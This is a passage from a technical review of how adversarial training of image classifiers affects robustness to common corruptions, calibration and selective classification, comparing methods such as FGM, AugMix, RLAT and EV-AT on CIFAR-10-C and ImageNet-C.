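| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

No single radius is best for every type of corruption. Accuracy on frost peaks at a radius of 0.05 and accuracy on impulse noise at 0.5, while accuracy on fog and contrast drops even at the smallest radius and keeps falling as the radius grows. At a radius of 1, average accuracy is back below that of ordinary training, because large losses on fog and contrast outweigh the gains on noise.

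Those losses plausibly occur because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image. Adversarial training teaches a network to disregard small differences, since an attacker could have produced them, and most differences in a foggy image are small. The two-class theory allowed for this kind of failure, in which the shift weakens the inputs that adversarial training relies on.

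About two thirds of FGM's average gain at radius 0.1 comes from the three noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, accuracy rises from 80.1% to 83.8%. Kireev and colleagues don't report ECE for each corruption, but if calibration mostly follows accuracy, it probably improved most on noise and may have worsened on fog and contrast, so the average is not a reliable guide for a user who expects fog.

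### Why such a small radius can help

The average l2 distance between a clean CIFAR-10 image and its foggy version is 2.8 at the mildest severity and 10.2 at the harshest. The latter is about a hundred times the best training radius. For snow, the distance reaches 12.2. Robustness to deliberate attacks does not extend to perturbations nearly that large.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show why training at such a small radius can still help with Gaussian noise. Suppose a model's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause a mistake. That part has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If noise of this strength causes an error rate μ, then

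$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away. A typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54, more than 20 times as far, but nearly all of that length runs sideways, parallel to the boundary.

By the same formula, if training pushes the boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.46, the model tolerates twice as much noise at the same error rate. Training that protects a small neighbourhood can therefore also protect against random changes many times larger.

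Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error for several networks. For most images, the estimate was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small attacks better but was no more robust to noise. The argument also covers only random noise. Fog moves every image in a systematic direction, which the network may handle badly.

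### Comparison with random noise

If the benefit of adversarial training comes mostly from resisting noise, training on noisy images could provide it too. Kireev and colleagues first added Gaussian noise to every training image, but this did worse than adversarial training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%, with an ECE of 13.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet-100-C was 46.7%, lower than with ordinary training.

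This happens because high-dimensional Gaussian noise vectors with the same σ all have nearly the same length, about 2.77 for σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on noisy images therefore gets examples from a thin shell around each photograph and none from inside it. When Kireev's group measured such a network's loss at different noise levels, it was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose on both sides, even towards clean images. They call this sigma-overfitting and suggest that it may be related to a similar failure, in which FGSM training protects a network only against perturbations exactly as long as the attack step.

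The fix is to add noise to only half of each batch, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) did in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 85.0% and ECE fell to 9.1%, both better than with FGM. On ImageNet-100-C, accuracy rose to 55.2% and ECE fell to 6.1%, although clean accuracy dropped to 83.8%. The fix is incomplete because the ImageNet-100 network still had a bump in its loss at σ = 0.2.

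Adversarial training did not benefit from leaving some training images clean. Attacking 25% or 50% of the images gave lower accuracy on corrupted images than attacking all of them, and attacking 75% gave about the same accuracy. The equal mixture of clean and attacked images that Goodfellow and colleagues chose as a first guess therefore has no advantage here.

The comparison with noise isn't entirely fair, since the test includes Gaussian noise. Dropping that one corruption would not be enough, because training on it also helps with shot and impulse noise. Averaging the published accuracies by type makes the comparison fairer:

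| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All except noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 69.6% | 76.9% | 85.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise, all images | 84.6% | 75.7% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian noise, half of images | 89.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| FGM, radius 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 83.8% |

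Without the noise corruptions, FGM and half-batch noise perform equally well. Adversarial training has the advantage of needing no prior knowledge of the test, but the direction of the perturbation seems to matter less here than in the MNIST experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues write that FGM training improves performance on every type of corruption, but these averages show a slight fall for weather, caused by fog.

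### Comparison with a gradient penalty

Small-radius adversarial training is roughly equivalent to a gradient penalty, so Kireev and colleagues also trained networks with such a penalty and tuned its strength. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 78.3%, compared with 83.4% for FGM, and nearly all of the improvement was on noise. They conclude that the penalty can't account for the benefit of adversarial training.

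This is true of the penalty as they used it, but the approximation may still hold at very small radii. FGM training at a radius of 0.01 reached 78.2%, almost the same as the penalty. The two diverge at larger radii, where curvature matters. The penalty may also have performed worse because this type of ResNet normally uses rectified linear units, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient penalties work poorly with them.

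### Perturbing the layers inside the network

FGM did better than FGSM on both datasets, so Kireev and colleagues looked for an even better way to measure the size of a change. One candidate, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network. This measure tends to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

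Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) avoids this search by adding perturbations directly to the outputs of several layers, including the input layer. It takes one gradient step in each layer, scaled to a separate l2 limit. One step is enough because the altered activations don't have to be ones that a real image could produce. Training with RLAT on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for FGM and 0.8 for ordinary training.

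RLAT alone was only slightly better than FGM. It was more useful combined with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple edits to an image and blends the results. One version of AugMix adds a consistency term, which penalizes the network for predicting differently on different edits of the same image. The ECE columns give the values before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | ImageNet-100-C accuracy | ImageNet-100-C ECE |
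|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT | 84.1% | 9.9% / 5.1% | 48.8% | 9.1% / 5.4% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 6.9% / 3.2% | 52.3% | 7.5% / 5.8% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5% | 4.5% / 1.3% | 54.8% | 4.7% / 5.3% |
| AugMix with consistency | 88.6% | 6.5% / 4.2% | 59.3% | 1.9% / 4.0% |
| AugMix with consistency and RLAT | 89.6% | 5.4% / 3.3% | 61.1% | 1.8% / 2.1% |

AugMix alone beats every form of adversarial training alone on both datasets, in both accuracy and unscaled ECE, so adversarial training is better used alongside image augmentation than in place of it. Combining plain FGM with AugMix gives most of the benefit, reaching 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

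Two rows are weak evidence that adversarial training can improve calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, adding RLAT to AugMix gives almost the same accuracy as adding the consistency term, but ECE after temperature scaling is 1.3% with RLAT and 4.2% with the consistency term. The difference could also mean that the consistency term harms calibration on this dataset. On ImageNet-100-C, the consistency term gives a very low ECE, which temperature scaling then doubles.

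AugMix may do well on the benchmark partly because its edits resemble some of the test corruptions. Rusak's group noticed that one of these edits, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks like JPEG damage. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* reports that AugMix does well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on a collection of real-world shifts.

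### The earlier disagreement

Before 2021, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had published, trained at 8/255, and found that its average accuracy on corrupted images was higher than an ordinary network's. It had the same weakness on contrast, where its accuracy at the highest severity was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. They could not test a properly robust ImageNet network because none was publicly available.

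A year later, Rusak and colleagues were able to test such networks and found the opposite. On full ImageNet-C, a published robust network lost a little accuracy on elastic distortion and JPEG compression and a great deal on other corruptions. They instead trained networks against a generator that learns which distribution of pixel noise causes the most classification errors. This worked well, though the training noise overlaps with the noise in the test.

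Also in 2020, Xie and colleagues reported that a form of adversarial training called AdvProp could improve accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's activations using averages taken over a batch, and these averages differ between clean and attacked images. AdvProp therefore keeps a separate set of these layers for each kind of image and uses only the clean set at test time.

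Differences in perturbation radius explain much of the disagreement. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kireev and colleagues, the same network gained eight points at a radius of 1/255 and lost about one at 8/255, so a researcher who tested only one radius could have concluded either that adversarial training helps or that it hurts. The radius also accounts for most of AdvProp's apparent advantage. With the radius tuned for both methods, AdvProp reached 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C and plain FGSM training 82.7%, with ECEs of 10.1% and 10.8%. AdvProp's separate layers preserved clean accuracy (94.7%) and almost all the accuracy on fog (88.2%), but its results on noise were weaker and training took up to 50% longer.

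*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared networks trained at a range of radii and found that smaller radii gave better accuracy on all kinds of corruption. On almost all of them, accuracy declined once the radius passed 1 or 2 on the paper's scale, probably in units of 1/255.

But the radius can't explain everything, because at 8/255 Ford's group found a gain and Kireev's found none. Kireev and colleagues attributed this to a different network and different training settings. Ford's group also left Gaussian noise out of the average and applied the corruptions in memory, while Kireev's used the published image files. On ImageNet images with the most severe Gaussian noise, one of Ford's networks was 57% accurate when the noise was applied in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, which had been JPEG-compressed.

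The effect also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100-C, even the best radius added less than one point of accuracy. For 18-layer networks on ImageNet photographs, tuning the radius mostly avoids the harm that Rusak's group found but does not produce a real gain.

### Full ImageNet-C and vision transformers

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, may benefit more. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained many types of network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It scored each network on ImageNet-C by dividing the network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and subtracting the average ratio from 1. A higher score is better, but it isn't an accuracy.

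With a strong training recipe, attacking half of each batch with PGD at a radius of 0.5/255 raised the ViT-B/16 transformer's ImageNet-C score from 41.5 to 48.5. Its clean accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%. The gain on ImageNet-100-C, at a similarly small radius, was much smaller.

A second result complicates the case for small radii. With a weaker recipe and a radius of 16/255, the same type of transformer improved its corruption score from 30.0 to 42.3, and its clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%. The ordinary version was probably overfitting, since dropout alone raised its corruption score to 40.5. Adversarial training may have acted largely as a regularizer here, as it seems to have done on MNIST in 2014.

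When Tang and colleagues adversarially perturbed every training image, convolutional networks did worse on ImageNet-C and transformers did slightly better. ResNet-50 also lost 18.5 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that the perturbation radius was far too large for improving robustness to corruption. The difference between the two types of network might shrink if each were trained with its own best radius.

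*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) combined adversarial training with training on rotated images, but the transformer was not especially robust on ImageNet-C, which surprised the researchers.

None of these transformer results includes ECE. The closest measure in Tang's benchmark is a score for how well a network separates familiar images from images of unknown classes. Adversarial training raised this score from 18.5 to 20.7 with the weaker recipe but lowered it from 20.9 to 19.5 with the stronger one, so the evidence on uncertainty is mixed even where accuracy clearly improved.

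No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled this gap by testing small-radius adversarial training and reporting calibration on full ImageNet-C, for either transformers or convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness across a broad set of ImageNet models, although they did find one (0.65) in a narrower set like that of an earlier study. Because they compared finished models, their results don't show how tuning the radius would affect any one model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the common corruptions themselves as its "adversarial" training images, with no attack on the network.

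## Comparisons of robustly trained models

Researchers have also compared already trained networks. These comparisons cover far more training methods than a controlled experiment can, but they do not control for other differences between the networks. Most of the robust networks below come from multi-step adversarial training at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, eight times the best FGSM radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

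Some of the findings should apply to FGSM training. If an FGSM-trained network stays accurate under PGD at 8/255, it resists much the same perturbations, so its confidence has probably changed in a similar way. The findings are less informative about small radii, where networks apparently became more accurate on corrupted images without becoming less confident, and they provide no information about a network that has collapsed.

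### Robust networks and their ordinary twins

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. They paired each with a network of the same architecture trained without adversarial training. A few of the robust networks used one-step adversarial training, including two by Wong and colleagues and one trained with GradAlign.

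They tested the pairs on clean images, PGD examples and Square Attack examples. None of the networks had trained on Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so it tested their robustness to an unfamiliar attack.

Grabinski's group defines overconfidence as a network's average confidence on its wrong predictions, and underconfidence as the average amount by which its confidence falls short of 1 on correct predictions. Measured this way, overconfidence was still 81.4% for the adversarially trained network that Goodfellow and colleagues reported on in 2014.

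The robust networks were less confident than their non-robust counterparts on clean images, whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, the non-robust CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The difference in overconfidence was consistent across pairs and also appeared on CIFAR-10-C images at the second-highest severity.

Architecture also affected confidence, which was unusually low for two of the CIFAR-10 architectures with or without adversarial training. One rescales the network's features and final weights to a fixed length, and the other combines three pretrained networks.

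The results on Square Attack are harder to interpret because they differ between datasets. On CIFAR, the ordinary networks were at least as accurate as the robust ones, and the researchers concluded that robust networks overfit to the attacks used in training. But on ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 11.5% while the robust ones kept between 42% and 61%, so the attack may simply have been too weak on CIFAR.

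### Less overconfident but worse calibrated

Lower confidence on mistakes doesn't guarantee better calibration, because a network may also lose confidence in its correct answers. The two measures combine as follows:

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o\,(1-a) - u\,a$$

Suppose an ordinary network is 95% accurate, with overconfidence of 0.80 and underconfidence of 0.01, and a robust network is 85% accurate, with overconfidence of 0.50 and underconfidence of 0.25. The ordinary network's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 3 percentage points. The robust network is much less overconfident by this measure, but its average confidence is 14 points below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 14%.

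These figures are invented, but Grabinski and colleagues found the same kind of exception. They report that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. This fits the two-class theory, in which adversarial training made a model underconfident on clean data. A temperature above 1 would also reduce overconfidence in this sense, and the study did not compare the pairs after temperature scaling.

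### Calibration errors that are too large

The study also reports a mean ECE for the CIFAR-10 networks, and at first sight the difference is enormous.

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The mean of 0.67 given for ordinary networks on clean data can't be a standard ECE. If a network is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE can't exceed the network's error rate. The ordinary networks' accuracies range from 76% to 96% and average 92%, which would limit their mean ECE to about 0.08. A mean of 0.67 would require extreme underconfidence, but the paper reports overconfidence.

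The paper's definition of ECE has an adjustable exponent, p, which gives extra weight to bins with large gaps. The standard ECE uses p = 1. Setting p to 2 would not be enough to explain the result, because the ECE of an overconfident network with 95% accuracy could then be at most 0.22.

The calibration figures also hardly change between clean images and PGD examples. A standard ECE would rise steeply for the non-robust twins, which classify most clean images correctly and nearly all PGD examples incorrectly. The robust networks' figure of 0.19 is also too high to be a standard ECE at their average accuracy of 87%, unless many of them are underconfident.

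According to the caption of an appendix table, robust CIFAR-100 networks have a significantly lower ECE on all samples, but the table's values under PGD are 0.231 for robust networks and 0.216 for ordinary ones. The main text cautions that ECE isn't meaningful under PGD because the ordinary networks get almost everything wrong. The plots of confidence on right and wrong answers are therefore better evidence than the ECE averages.

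### What else differs between the twins

Some of the robust networks had extra training data, but none of their counterparts without adversarial training did. More data can improve both accuracy and calibration, and any such benefit is counted as an effect of adversarial training in this comparison.

The training recipes also differed between the twins, which Grabinski's group trained with one fixed recipe for 125 epochs on CIFAR, and the robust networks, which came from many research groups with their own schedules and losses. In ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network was more accurate on clean images, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The robust network with the highest clean accuracy scored 92.2%, and its twin scored 87.9%.

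The group downloaded the ordinary counterparts of the robust ImageNet networks because its own training worked poorly. The paper lists the ordinary 50-layer ResNet with a clean accuracy of 76.1% in one table and 80.4% in another, so it is unclear which version produced the confidence results. The finding that the robust networks had lower overconfidence and ECE than the ordinary ones is tentative, both for this reason and because there were only five robust networks.

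These problems probably can't explain why overconfidence fell so consistently, but they make it impossible to say how much of the fall comes from adversarial training.

### Calibration and ranking

Many users care less about the exact probability than about which answers to trust. A hospital might let a model handle the scans it classifies with the highest confidence and send the rest to a doctor. This is called selective classification, and it depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones.

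Two invented models each classify 80 of 100 images correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Surer half | Confidence 0.99, 50 of 50 correct | Confidence 0.85, 42 of 50 correct |
| Less sure half | Confidence 0.90, 30 of 50 correct | Confidence 0.75, 38 of 50 correct |
| ECE | 15.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistakes if a person checks the less sure half | 0 | 8 |

B has a lower ECE than A but ranks errors much worse. B's confidences match its accuracy, but they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing 0.90 with 0.60 would fix A's calibration, whereas no rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences can improve B's separation of right and wrong answers.

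The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A has an AUROC of 0.81 and B has 0.56. An AUROC of 0.5 means that ranking answers by confidence finds errors no better than chance.

AUROC does not depend on how many errors a model makes, so researchers also use measures that reflect accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs a model accepts, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, usually the share it gets wrong. Averaging this risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains.

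A single confident mistake can distort AURC. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100%, however good the rest of the ranking is. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It measures accepted mistakes as a share of all inputs, rather than only the accepted ones, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 50%.

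The same paper shows that AUGRC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is the sum of two parts. The first is a penalty for ranking the model's errors poorly. The second depends only on accuracy and would remain even with perfect ranking. Models A and B both have an accuracy part of 2%, but their ranking parts are 3% and 7%, so their AUGRCs are 5% and 9%.

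### How well robust networks rank their errors

Grabinski and colleagues found that, on clean CIFAR images, ordinary networks ranked their errors only slightly better on average than robust networks did. They also report the AUROC of six individual CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| Same type, adversarial training | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
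| Same type, FGSM training and changed pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 28-layer WideResNet, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Same type, adversarial training | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Same type, adversarial training and learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

On clean images, the ordinary network's confidence is the best at separating correct answers from wrong ones for both architectures. Under PGD, its wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than its correct ones, so rejecting the least confident answers would discard the few that are correct. The confidence of robustly trained networks is much more useful under this attack.

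The FGSM-trained network is the most relevant to one-step training. Its pooling layer removes fine detail from the feature maps before shrinking them, because shrinking them directly can create false patterns. The group trained ten copies with Wong and colleagues' script at a radius of 8/255. All ten assigned high confidence to correct answers and lower confidence to wrong ones. One-step training can therefore produce the same general pattern as PGD training, though the changed pooling may be largely responsible.

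On corrupted images, the study concludes in one passage that robust networks predict their errors better, but in the discussion that robust and ordinary networks do so equally well. The results for individual corruptions may explain this inconsistency. Robust networks ranked errors better on average but worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which change an image's overall colours. Fog and contrast were also the corruptions on which adversarial training lowered accuracy in the controlled experiments. On clean ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network separated right from wrong answers better than any of the five robust ones.

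### A shared protocol for selective classification

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, avoided many of the problems with published checkpoints by training every network themselves. They compared seven adversarial methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same two architectures, four kinds of image augmentation and three random seeds. They trained each CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs. They measured accuracy and AUGRC on clean images, on the common corruptions and under AutoAttack, mainly at a perturbation size of 8/255.

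The methods include:

- plain adversarial training on PGD examples
- TRADES, which fits clean images and penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked versions
- IKL-AT, which measures those differences with a modified formula
- versions of the first two with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that also trains against harmful changes to the weights

The table shows clean and AutoAttack results for a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over all four augmentations. The values in the last two columns were calculated by applying the AUGRC formula to the published accuracies and are not in the paper.

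| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Part due to accuracy | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Plain with AWP | 68.07% | 8.02% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| TRADES with AWP | 70.29% | 7.68% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52% | 5.2% | 1.3% |

IKL-AT is more accurate than plain adversarial training but slightly worse as a selective classifier. Its better accuracy should have lowered AUGRC by about one point, but its poorer ranking cancelled that gain. Sournac and colleagues conclude that better robust accuracy does not reliably improve uncertainty estimates.

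However, the reversal between these two methods appears with only two of the four augmentations. The protocol also did not remove all differences in training. IKL-AT used AWP, a higher initial learning rate and a different learning-rate schedule, so the loss function may not explain all of the change in ranking.

The corrupted images give clearer evidence that two robust networks can be almost equally accurate under distribution shift but differ substantially in how well their confidence identifies mistakes. Averaged over the augmentations, accuracy was 76.0% for plain adversarial training and 76.3% for IKL-AT. Their AUROCs were 83.6% and 77.0%, and their AUGRCs, for which lower is better, were 5.9% and 7.0%.

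### Why AutoAttack makes ranking look easy

Sournac's group attributes the failures under attack to wrong predictions that are confident enough to pass the rejection threshold. For instance, a model trained using TRADES with AWP and AugMix augmentation could classify only 26% of the AutoAttack images while keeping its error rate on them at or below 5%.

But the same networks have a higher AUROC under AutoAttack (90% to 98%) than on clean images (77% to 87%). Part of the difficulty is that the networks misclassify nearly half of the attacked images, so many mistakes get through even with a good ranking.

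The attack procedure may also make the ranking look better than it should. The standard AutoAttack code returns the original image when all its attacks fail. The model's correct answers are then on unaltered images, where the attack has not lowered its confidence, so its mistakes are easier to pick out. PGD alters every image, including those the model still classifies correctly.

The results under 100-step PGD support this explanation. With Cutout augmentation, which masks part of each training image, IKL-AT had an AUGRC of 14.1% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack. PGD is normally the weaker attack, so accuracy can't explain the worse AUGRC under PGD. If IKL-AT classified about 60% of the PGD images correctly, close to its average over the four augmentations, its AUROC was about 75%, compared with 90% under AutoAttack. A similar effect could have raised the AUROCs that Grabinski's group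 measured on attacked images.

### No ordinary network for comparison

All seven methods in the 2026 benchmark involve adversarial training, so the benchmark can compare them with each other but can't show whether any of them makes a better selective classifier than an ordinary network. It also doesn't use ECE, so its uncertainty results concern how predictions are ranked, not how well they are calibrated.

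The closest baseline to an ordinary network is one trained with the new method, EV-AT, without its adversarial alignment term. That network classified only 39% of clean images correctly, so it cannot stand in for a properly trained ordinary network.

The results of Grabinski and colleagues allow a rough comparison, on clean CIFAR-10 images, of the two 28-layer WideResNets in the AUROC table. If the ordinary network has the 95.1% accuracy listed for the robust network's counterpart, its AUGRC is 0.4%, compared with 1.6% for the robust network at 89.7% accuracy. The ordinary network is clearly better on clean images, but under a strong attack its accuracy is zero and its AUGRC is 50%, the worst possible.

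Corrupted images lie between these cases. Plain adversarial training reached 76.0% accuracy on them, while Kireev and colleagues measured 75.6% for an ordinary 28-layer wide network. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so the similar accuracies are weak evidence of equal performance. A fair comparison would need an ordinary network trained under the same protocol.

### Training evidence as well as probabilities

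In EV-AT (evidential adversarial training), the network outputs a number α for each class, which is at least 1 and grows with the evidence for that class. The class's probability is its α divided by the sum of the α values for all classes. With three classes, values of 8, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.8, and so do values of 80, 10 and 10. The second set has ten times the total, which represents much more certainty about those probabilities. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

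Each training step has three parts:

1. The network receives a loss on clean images that rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others.
2. PGD looks for the change to the image that most alters the logarithms of the α values.
3. A second loss penalizes the difference between the values for the clean and altered images.

The attack in the second step doesn't use the label. Like virtual adversarial training, EV-AT trains the network to keep its clean prediction under attack, but the aim is to preserve the amount of evidence as well as the probabilities. It also uses AWP.

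On CIFAR-10, EV-AT had the best average accuracy and AUGRC of all seven methods. Sournac and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining the evidence loss with the alignment term. Most of the AUGRC improvement over IKL-AT does come from better ranking, but almost all of the improvement over plain adversarial training comes from higher accuracy. Plain adversarial training had a higher average AUROC than EV-AT over clean and AutoAttack images with three of the four augmentations, and it ranked errors slightly better on corrupted images.

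The ablations suggest that AWP is important to EV-AT. With AugMix augmentation, removing AWP raised EV-AT's AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of plain adversarial training, which doesn't use AWP. Replacing the evidence loss with cross-entropy gave 7.9%, so neither the evidence loss nor AWP was enough by itself to improve on plain adversarial training.

Another check used the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the rejection score for every method and 100-step PGD as the attack. EV-AT still had the lowest average AUGRC over clean and attacked images, but it led TRADES with AWP by only about half a point with each of the two augmentations tested. Under AutoAttack, EV-AT had led the best older method by 0.8 and 1.2 points.

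On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT had better average accuracy than EV-AT (47.9% to 46.9%) and better AUGRC (17.5% to 18.0%). With Cutout instead, EV-AT was better on both measures. EV-AT also beat IKL-AT on Tiny-ImageNet, but it has not yet been tested on full ImageNet or with a transformer.

### Lowering confidence on attacked images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) had already tried to control confidence directly in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. According to Grabinski and colleagues, the method trains a model to predict the usual labels for clean images and equal probabilities for all classes for adversarial examples, which is 10% per class on CIFAR-10.

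This method trains the network to be unsure about an attacked image, so that a user can reject it, whereas adversarial training usually teaches the network to recognize the object despite the attack. It also avoids assigning the same label with full certainty to every point within the radius. Because the method depends on rejection, a test of robust accuracy that forces an answer for every image would not measure its intended benefit.

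Low confidence under attack need not improve calibration on clean data, because the clean labels still train the network toward a probability of 1. Qin and colleagues tested the method on clean images with a 28-layer WideResNet. ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the ordinary network's 2.5%. On CIFAR-100 it was 8.0%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary training.

These results come from PGD examples with a radius of 0.01, or 2.55/255. Qin's group chose a small radius because it improved calibration more than a larger one and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The paper gives the attack's step size as 0.025, which is larger than the radius. Unless that is a misprint, every step moved nearly all pixels to the edge of the allowed range, and the training examples varied much less than PGD examples normally do. The comparison doesn't include corrupted images, so it can't show whether the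 lower confidence on attacked images extends to distribution shift.

### Are easily attacked images badly calibrated?

Qin and colleagues mainly compared images rather than networks. Using ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they measured how large an l2 change an attack needed to alter the prediction on each clean test image. They sorted the images by that distance into ten equal groups and computed accuracy, confidence and ECE for each group.

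Accuracy and confidence were both lower for easily attacked images, but confidence didn't fall enough to match accuracy. ECE was generally highest for these images and close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. Predictions for easily attacked images also varied more between separately trained networks. On ImageNet, however, predictions for the most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated. Qin et al. suggest that the larger dataset may have reduced overfitting.

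Making a network harder to attack does not necessarily make it better calibrated, as the earlier example with two overlapping classes shows. The true log-odds there are 2x, so a logistic model with a weight of 2 is perfectly calibrated. A model with a weight of 4 would double the log-odds and be overconfident.

| Distance from the boundary | True probability | Model's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
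| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.018 |

The model is badly calibrated on inputs that are fairly easy to attack and almost calibrated on those far from the decision boundary. The inputs closest to the boundary have only a small calibration gap, much like the ImageNet exception. Halving the logits would correct every gap without moving the boundary, so every input would be as easy to attack as before. General overconfidence can therefore produce this pattern even when vulnerability has no effect on calibration.

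Good calibration on the hardest-to-attack images also has a simpler explanation. Networks classify nearly all of these images correctly, so even a confidence of 1 is only slightly too high.

### Using vulnerability to soften labels

Easily attacked images can still show where confidence needs to come down. Qin's group used them in a method called adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Ordinary label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and shares it among all classes. AR-AdaLS learns a separate amount for each of ten groups of training images:

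1. Attack an ordinary network with the same architecture, and sort the training and validation images into ten groups by how large a change each attack needs.
2. Start with a target probability of 1 for the correct class in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare average confidence with accuracy in each validation group.
4. If confidence is too high in a group, lower the target for the matching training group. If it is too low, raise the target.

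The update for each group is

$$\text{new target} = \text{old target} - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

where α now stands for the learning rate. With α = 0.005, a group with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6 has its target lowered by 0.001 after each pass. If the gap lasted for 100 passes, the target would fall from 1 to 0.9.

AR-AdaLS trains the network only on clean images and uses the attack only to sort them, so it is not adversarial training. Any success it has is evidence for using images' vulnerability to the attack to choose their labels.

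The table gives average ECE on corrupted images. AdaLS adjusts the target in the same way as AR-AdaLS but treats all images as one group, so comparing the two isolates the effect of sorting images into groups. Each ensemble has five networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| AdaLS | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 6.4% | 6.9% |
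| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Ensemble of AR-AdaLS networks | 5.5% | 5.1% |
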